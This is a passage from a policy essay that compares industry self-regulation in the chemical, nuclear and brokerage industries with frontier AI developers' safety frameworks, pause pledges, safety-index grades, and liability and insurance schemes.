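The evidence that members made little effort is stronger than the evidence that polluters joined for cover. The founding participants were the companies that already belonged to the trade association, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. The finding that members improved more slowly is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, though that method relies only on the few that joined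 or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up its members' improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure accidents, although an accident had prompted the programme.

Other work reaches similar conclusions, but much of it is by the same researchers. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme. After Lenox presented a follow-up, the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported his view that the industry was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business'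 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

After part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. Around 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. A team of about 20 people, some of them from other power companies, studies data from the plant for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. With the review that follows, an inspection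 takes five to six weeks, according to the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2011).

The plant's chief executive receives the findings in person. INPO also grades every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal, but does not publish the assessments. The industry's collective insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost money. Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive, testified in 2010 that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

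INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives, so it is no more independent of its industry than the chemical association is. The title of the standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), suggests why INPO could still be strict. An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the plants, so each utility had a stake in the safety of the worst plant as well as its own. The commentator Aashish Reddy points out that US law adds to this stake by making every operator contribute to the damages after a major accident.

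People disagree about how much of INPO's success comes from the threat of government action. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes it to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private peer review, not to federal authority or fines. Rees gives more weight to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure has therefore always been backed by a regulator, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

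Performance improved. In the 1980s a typical US reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output, and by 2010 it produced about 91%. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. But these are Ellis's figures, and INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every utility was a member and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of the safety work may therefore have paid for itself, which makes restraint far easier to sustain than in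 the race models.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems persist for years. In 2026 the NRC's chair defended a plan for fewer inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If self-regulation works partly because the regulator might step in, its success can be used to justify weakening that regulator.

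Another problem is that few new reactor companies have joined INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit before the company knew what the NRC would require. Some have since developed closer ties with INPO, and in July Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported the first full membership for an advanced reactor company. But most of these companies have never built a reactor, and they have not yet seen INPO's methods save them any money.

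### Stockbrokers: a private body with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how this supervised self-regulation works. FINRA drafts rules, which the SEC approves and can amend or delete. FINRA then inspects its members and punishes violations. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Membership is compulsory, so a broker cannot escape the rules by leaving. The Cato Institute lists expulsion among FINRA's powers, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

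These powers have not prevented major frauds. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from a brokerage firm that FINRA supervised, until the scheme collapsed in 2008. The fraud was in the firm's investment advice business, where FINRA had little authority. The SEC had authority there but also missed the fraud, so both public and private supervision failed.

FINRA has critics on the left and the right. Graham Steele (2026), drawing on the history of financial regulation for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues that self-regulatory bodies like FINRA can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A 2025 article in the Washington Examiner called for abolishing these bodies, which it described as opaque, unaccountable and private, with powers that belong to government. But *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), published by the same outlet a year later, argues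 that the model may suit AI because the technology changes faster than federal agencies usually write rules.

Google proposed a FINRA-style body for frontier AI in June 2026, and Hassabis published his own version in July. In his plan, industry would pay for a standards body under federal supervision, and independent technical experts would review models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said it was unclear what tests this proposal would require or who would pay for them. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order to create the body had circulated within the administration but had stalled.

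Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, gives the most detailed design. The body would cover every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its staff would audit both released models and those that companies use only internally. If it failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, a federal supervisor could impose one. Thomas prefers this to an ordinary agency partly because good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Law professor Kevin Frazier also argues that government currently lacks the capacity to detect the risks of frontier models or judge developers' safeguards, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

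The main objection is that developers would run the body in their own interest. FINRA supervises thousands of firms, while a handful of developers would dominate an AI equivalent. Thomas would give independent governors a majority and fund the body through a levy on computing providers, so that no developer could threaten its budget. He also expects rivalry to help with enforcement, because each rule costs some developers more than others and at least one company should usually want it enforced. This argument is plausible for rules that hurt a competitor, but rivalry would not help enforce a precaution that every developer finds expensive.

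### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The chemical and nuclear programmes both arose because competitors shared a reputation. The nuclear programme also had inspectors who could see how each plant performed, penalties for poor performance, a regulator that could step in, and members who did not profit from one another's accidents. In the securities industry, FINRA relies less on a shared reputation because its members are required to belong.

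A shared reputation gives companies a reason to form a programme, but also a reason to shirk. Suppose a precaution costs one company $100,000 and spares its industry $1 million in expected damage to its reputation, spread equally. Among 180 companies, roughly the membership of the chemical association, the company that pays would avoid about $5,600 in damage. Among 26, the number of US nuclear utilities around 2011, it would avoid about $38,000, so it would still need outside pressure. Among five AI developers, it would avoid $200,000 and would take the precaution without outside pressure. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage, though it also makes capture easier.

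The nuclear utilities cooperated because the public was likely to blame them all for one company's accident. It is less clear that AI developers share a reputation to the same degree. The public seems wary of the whole industry: 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress, according to Thomas's April article in Lawfare. Such distrust leads trade associations to impose codes on their members, according to Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes. But if customers and recruits can tell developers apart, as Amodei's race to the top requires, a careful company may gain business from a rival's accident and so have less reason to help that rival improve.

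Government regulation also reduced economic competition between the utilities, according to King and Lenox's summary of Rees, so they had little business to take from each other. By contrast, an AI developer that withdraws a faulty model can lose customers to a rival the same day. Where catastrophes are concerned, AI developers may well be hostages of each other too, since a large enough accident would bring restrictions on every developer or harm them all directly. But INPO also works by collecting and sharing reports of minor problems, which a competing AI developer has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

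Outsiders can see much less of an AI developer's performance than of a chemical plant's emissions. King and Lenox had comparable data for thousands of facilities because the law required companies to report it, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no agreed equivalent of pounds of toxic emissions. Training compute is measurable, but Thomas acknowledges that it indicates scale rather than capability. Outsiders can test released models, but they would need access to the company to examine unreleased ones. INPO's experience suggests that the results of such examinations need not be public, as long as someone who sees them can act on them.

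Sanctions are also mostly missing. Developers can stay out of the existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and in April 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab outside it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the signatories of the September accord to be "policing each other", but Rugaber and colleagues report that he described the accord only as "morally binding". Competition law could make stronger peer penalties risky, so Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from it. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with a similar exemption, and the government could buy AI only from developers that follow the standards.

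On the other hand, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from the history of nuclear power and aviation that voluntary programmes can still be important, because they draw on the companies' own expertise and resources. It makes recommendations to national regulators as well as to the industry groups. The nuclear case supports the point about expertise, since the NRC's own chair told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

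The US government can intervene against AI developers, but it has done so unpredictably. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The threat of such action might push developers to write their own rules, as Thomas hopes. But a nuclear operator knows that it needs a federal licence and roughly what the NRC will look for, whereas an AI developer that cannot predict what will trigger a ban does not know which precautions would prevent it. Thomas would build a permanent supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. That would need legislation, and courts would require the supervisor to approve the private body's rules before they took effect.

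Foreign competition is a harder problem for AI than it was for any of the older industries' programmes. US developers can lose customers to Chinese models, whereas US nuclear plants do not compete with Chinese plants for customers. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the same tests, and would keep a register of approved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He concedes that determined users would get around these rules. The rules would also not slow research in China. In the long term, Google proposes that each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals, which would require governments to trust one another's regulators.

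## Company safety frameworks and what competition did to them

Since 2023, AI developers have regulated themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which each company writes, applies and revises for itself. Developers have no inspectors like the nuclear industry's and no compulsory membership body like the stockbrokers'. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first one that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy.

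### From a threshold to a pause

A framework consists of if-then rules. Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons, as it stood before 2026, had four steps.

1. The company defines a capability threshold. In this case it is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
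2. Staff evaluate new models against the threshold. From October 2024 they repeated the full assessment whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. They had to make the case that the model was still well short of the threshold.
3. If they cannot make that case, the company applies stricter safeguards. Anthropic calls the set for this threshold AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It includes classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also includes better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
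4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back and stops training more powerful ones.

Anthropic reached the third step in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution and found the cost reasonable.

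### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer quoted this wording after the company had removed it. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as defining the safeguards that would keep risk at an acceptable level.

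Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it withdrew this promise. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company then began assessing models every six months instead of every three, because testing so often had made the tests less thorough. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

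Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, arguing, for example, that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. It also added new thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research. These edits are weak evidence of competitive pressure, because rules written before anyone knows how to test for a danger will have to be revised anyway. They do show how easily a company can change a rule that only it enforces. Anthropic's board approves each revision after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

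The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On the industry-wide measures, Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public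 case, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's argument for withdrawing the promise rests mostly on competition. Ambiguous tests and unattainable security don't explain the withdrawal on their own, because a company that cannot show its model is safe can stop until it can. Stopping is unattractive mainly because rivals would continue, and the political climate matters because only governments could make them stop too. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared that one developer would pause while the rest raced ahead, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

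Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on which developers continue. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stopped on its own still achieved part of the benefit of a common rule, but the model assumes that all labs are equally careful. Anthropic assumes that the developers that continued would have weaker safeguards than its own, which may be true, but Anthropic has an interest in believing it.

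Critics object that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. They ask why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't. In the company's defence, it changed the rule openly. It says it rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, because this would undermine the policy's intent.

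Anthropic replaced the promise mostly with disclosure. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, and every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its models. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

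### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
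- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a similar argument. It will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.

These are the promises of a player in an assurance game. They don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, where Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. That case may be common. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead would be rare. The other promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and one secretive company could keep Anthropic from getting it. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

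Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

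Suppose two careful developers each block 90% of attempts at misuse, and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. If both careful developers had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition. It could argue that criminals who already have the careless model gain little from a second one. One developer's low standard would then lead the others to lower theirs, even though each step looked reasonable.

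According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Framework that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the AI industry adopts them broadly. This acknowledgement describes what security can achieve, whereas OpenAI's clause permits the company to change its rules. Google DeepMind's position still gives it a reason to do less when others do little, because one company's security measures do little to stop thieves who can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

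Google DeepMind has also tightened part of its framework despite competition. In April 2026 it raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the revision an improvement overall, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

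### Pledges to governments, and attempts to score them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House's request. They agreed, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. More companies joined later, including Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' public record against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group.

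That looks better than the record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members improved no faster than outsiders. But the Forum's members in this study were some of the largest developers, with the most to disclose and the most staff to document it, so membership may have had little to do with their scores. The scoring also depends on public information, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it could score badly. The study attributes much of the uncertainty to the commitments themselves. Many were vague, and neither the companies nor the White House set up any way to monitor them, so two years later outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

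In May 2024, 16 developers signed a more specific pledge in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Companies in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had now made a promise similar to Anthropic's, but each chose its own thresholds.

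The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By July 2026 all four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. Reviewers described the weaker pledges as "moving goalposts" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

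| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
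| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

The existential safety grades cover efforts to prevent catastrophe from AI that people can no longer control. The panel gave credit for work on monitoring models and preventing loss of control, but judged that work entirely inadequate. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades, three stayed the same and Meta improved. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework and received an F for existential safety two years later.

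These grades are expert opinions, and the panel is not a neutral sample of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. The four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also had the four lowest scores. Careless companies may prefer not to answer, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to give them credit for.

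The index is an attempt to make competition reward safety by letting customers, staff and the public compare companies. It has had some success in getting companies to disclose more. At first, hardly any wanted to take part in the survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time, and five took part in 2026 as well. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey already influences discussions inside the companies. The grades so far show no general improvement.

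### Copying in both directions

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a race to the top, and some practices spread. OpenAI adopted a similar framework within a few months. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's for questions about biological weapons. Legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on the voluntary frameworks when they began requiring large developers to publish similar ones. Later, Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access), and the White House accord of September 2026 encouraged similar steps across the industry.

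It is harder to show that Anthropic's example caused all this. Other companies could have taken the idea of a framework from METR, which had proposed it, and governments were also pressing for frameworks. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's but only a few days before the Seoul summit. Amodei's stories about recruits are the most direct evidence of pressure between companies, but Mowshowitz suspects that they may partly mislead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he suggests that candidates may praise a safety practice to appear a good cultural fit for Anthropic. A rival that hears the same praise may then overestimate how much the practice matters in recruiting.

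Companies have also followed one another in relaxing their rules. The index describes four that weakened their pause pledges. It also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether military work is a lapse in safety, but the bans were voluntary limits on what a company would sell, and none stayed intact.

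A race to the top may also speed up the AI development it is meant to make safer. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, thinks the tradeoff is a bad one. Amodei also says that a company in second place can still influence the others. If so, Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while accelerating the field less.

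This history can be read as showing that competition dissolves voluntary promises, or that the frameworks produced testing and disclosure that would not otherwise exist. Both readings fit much of the evidence if precautions are separated by how much a company gives up to take them. Publishing a document, running tests and filtering dangerous questions cost little compared with a company's revenue, and several companies now do all three. A company that stops work while rivals continue could lose its position, and the companies that had promised to do so withdrew or weakened the promise. The frameworks are therefore better evidence that self-regulation works for inexpensive precautions than for those that threaten a company's position.

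It is uncertain how much of the testing and disclosure would have happened anyway. Developers need to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and some would probably have published safety results for their own reasons. New laws also require part of the disclosure. However, OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety practices, and says some of those practices go beyond what the law requires.

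A dispute in autumn 2026 gives clearer evidence that a published threshold can be useful. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, however much AI contributes. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

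Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Without the published threshold, METR would have had no definite claim to dispute and investors would have had no such disclosure. But METR could not order Anthropic to do anything, and crossing the threshold obliged the company to stop only if it was clearly ahead or all its relevant rivals were demonstrably careful.

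On 30 November Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on its developers' and users' intentions. He described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident. If the company's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, especially as rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated that weekend.

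The delay shows that a company can hold back for a while without a binding promise, though Anthropic alone decides when to resume. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try the idea alone for 14 days, so it is prepared to wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

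## Liability, insurance and investors as checks on AI developers

How long a developer will wait depends partly on what an accident would cost it. Courts can raise that cost by making the developer pay for harm to other people, whereas company policies do not change it. Insurers and shareholders may then bear part of the cost, which gives them a reason to care how carefully the company works.

People who suffer harm can sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which US courts apply to some defective products, it pays even if it was careful. One classic test of negligence asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. By that test, skipping the month of extra testing in the first example would clearly be negligent, because the testing cost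 $5 million and spared outsiders $90 million. The developer would also lose $15 million in sales by testing, but a rival would gain them, so a court has little reason to count them as a cost to society, and competitive pressure is in theory a poor excuse for skipping the testing.

### Damages in the two-lab race

With *D* = 100, the two-lab example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs work fast. Now suppose a court charges damages *L* to the lab that causes a disaster, and nothing to its rival. The chance that a lab will have to pay depends on how both labs work:

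- 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 if both are careful
- 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if both are fast
- 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is fast and its rival careful
- 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 if it is careful and its rival fast

Subtracting the expected damages from the old payoffs, care is the better reply to a careful rival when

47 − 0.01*L* > 47.6 − 0.16*L*, so when *L* is above 4.

It is the better reply to a fast rival when

3.2 − 0.004*L* > 20 − 0.1*L*, so when *L* is above 175.

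| Damages *L* | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47 | 47.6 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 46 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 200 | 45 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

Very small damages are enough to make mutual care stable, but getting a lab out of a race that has already started takes much larger ones. It still helps that only the lab at fault pays, because a careful lab then avoids *L* when its fast rival causes the disaster. Both labs suffer *D* whoever is at fault, so if the penalty were instead an increase in *D*, it would have to rise by about 467 before care became a lab's best choice whatever its rival did.

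A lab that can pay at most 100 in damages never reaches the threshold of 175, so it remains in an assurance game. It should be careful if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful too. That bar is fairly low, but it assumes that victims always win their cases. If they can prove their case only one time in ten, the lab expects to pay 10 per disaster and should be careful only if it is about 95% sure that its rival will be.

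### Harm larger than the company

The legal economist Steven Shavell called one limit of liability the judgment-proof problem. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), he argued that a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets, so it takes too little care and its victims are only partly compensated.

How much this matters for AI depends on the developer and the accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as showing $131 billion on hand. Suppose the company faced a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected damage to outsiders by $5 billion. But if the company could lose no more than its $131 billion, the precaution would save it only $655 million in expected losses, so it would have no financial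 reason to spend more than that.

The richest developers could mostly pay the damages from smaller accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic could now pay that from its own funds, but a start-up could not. Even Anthropic's victims might have to compete with other creditors, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A ruinous judgment would cost shareholders the value of the business as well as the cash, so a high valuation is a modest safeguard.

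Liability can also be too strong or too erratic. By the 1980s, uncertainty about American tort law had caused a panic in the insurance market, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and municipalities could not afford insurance or could not get it. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, according to the same paper, so few produce a precedent. An AI developer may therefore wait years to learn what the courts expect of it, while its models change every few months.

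### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. If an AI system caused a modest accident of a kind associated with a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The developer would then pay for the possible catastrophe while it was still solvent.

Suppose deploying a model in a certain way carries a 10% chance of a $20 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster has an expected cost of $100 million. If the court adds $1 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million. This equals the disaster's expected cost, so the developer has the right incentive.

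*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) sets out the objections. Nobody has used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is fifty times the compensation. Accidents that correlate with catastrophic risk may also be hard to identify. If a developer can prevent the small accidents without fixing the cause of the large one, it avoids the damages but the danger remains. Finally, the size of the awards would be unreliable, because juries would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million.

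*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favors making government the insurer of last resort and charging each developer a premium based on its risk, if that risk can be priced accurately. Officials would face the same unknown probability as Weil's juries, but they could estimate it before an accident, with specialist help, and charge every developer instead of only those that have accidents. Neither scheme can compensate anyone for human extinction.

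### What insurers can do, and what they exclude

An insurer sets a premium to cover the claims it expects, plus its costs and profit. For a developer with a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million claim, expected claims are $10 million a year. If an audit shows that the developer has halved that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $5 million without reducing its expected profit. The developer then saves money every year, not just in the rare year when the precaution prevents an accident. An insurer can also require an audit before providing cover, which lets an outsider examine practices that rivals and customers can't see.

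Voluntary insurance restrains AI developers only if they want the cover. A company that can cover a $20 billion loss itself may prefer to do without an insurer's inspections, and one that expects to go bankrupt in a larger accident gains little by insuring against it. The law can avoid both problems by making insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers. Even then, an insurer cares about losses only up to its policy limit, and competing insurers may win business by asking fewer questions.

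Correlated losses are harder to insure than unrelated ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use chatbots, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, or $100 million. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of more than twenty claims is about 0.2%. But if all the chatbots run on one model with a serious flaw, the insurer could face 1,000 claims at once, or $10 billion. Insuring more businesses does not spread this risk if they all use the same few models.

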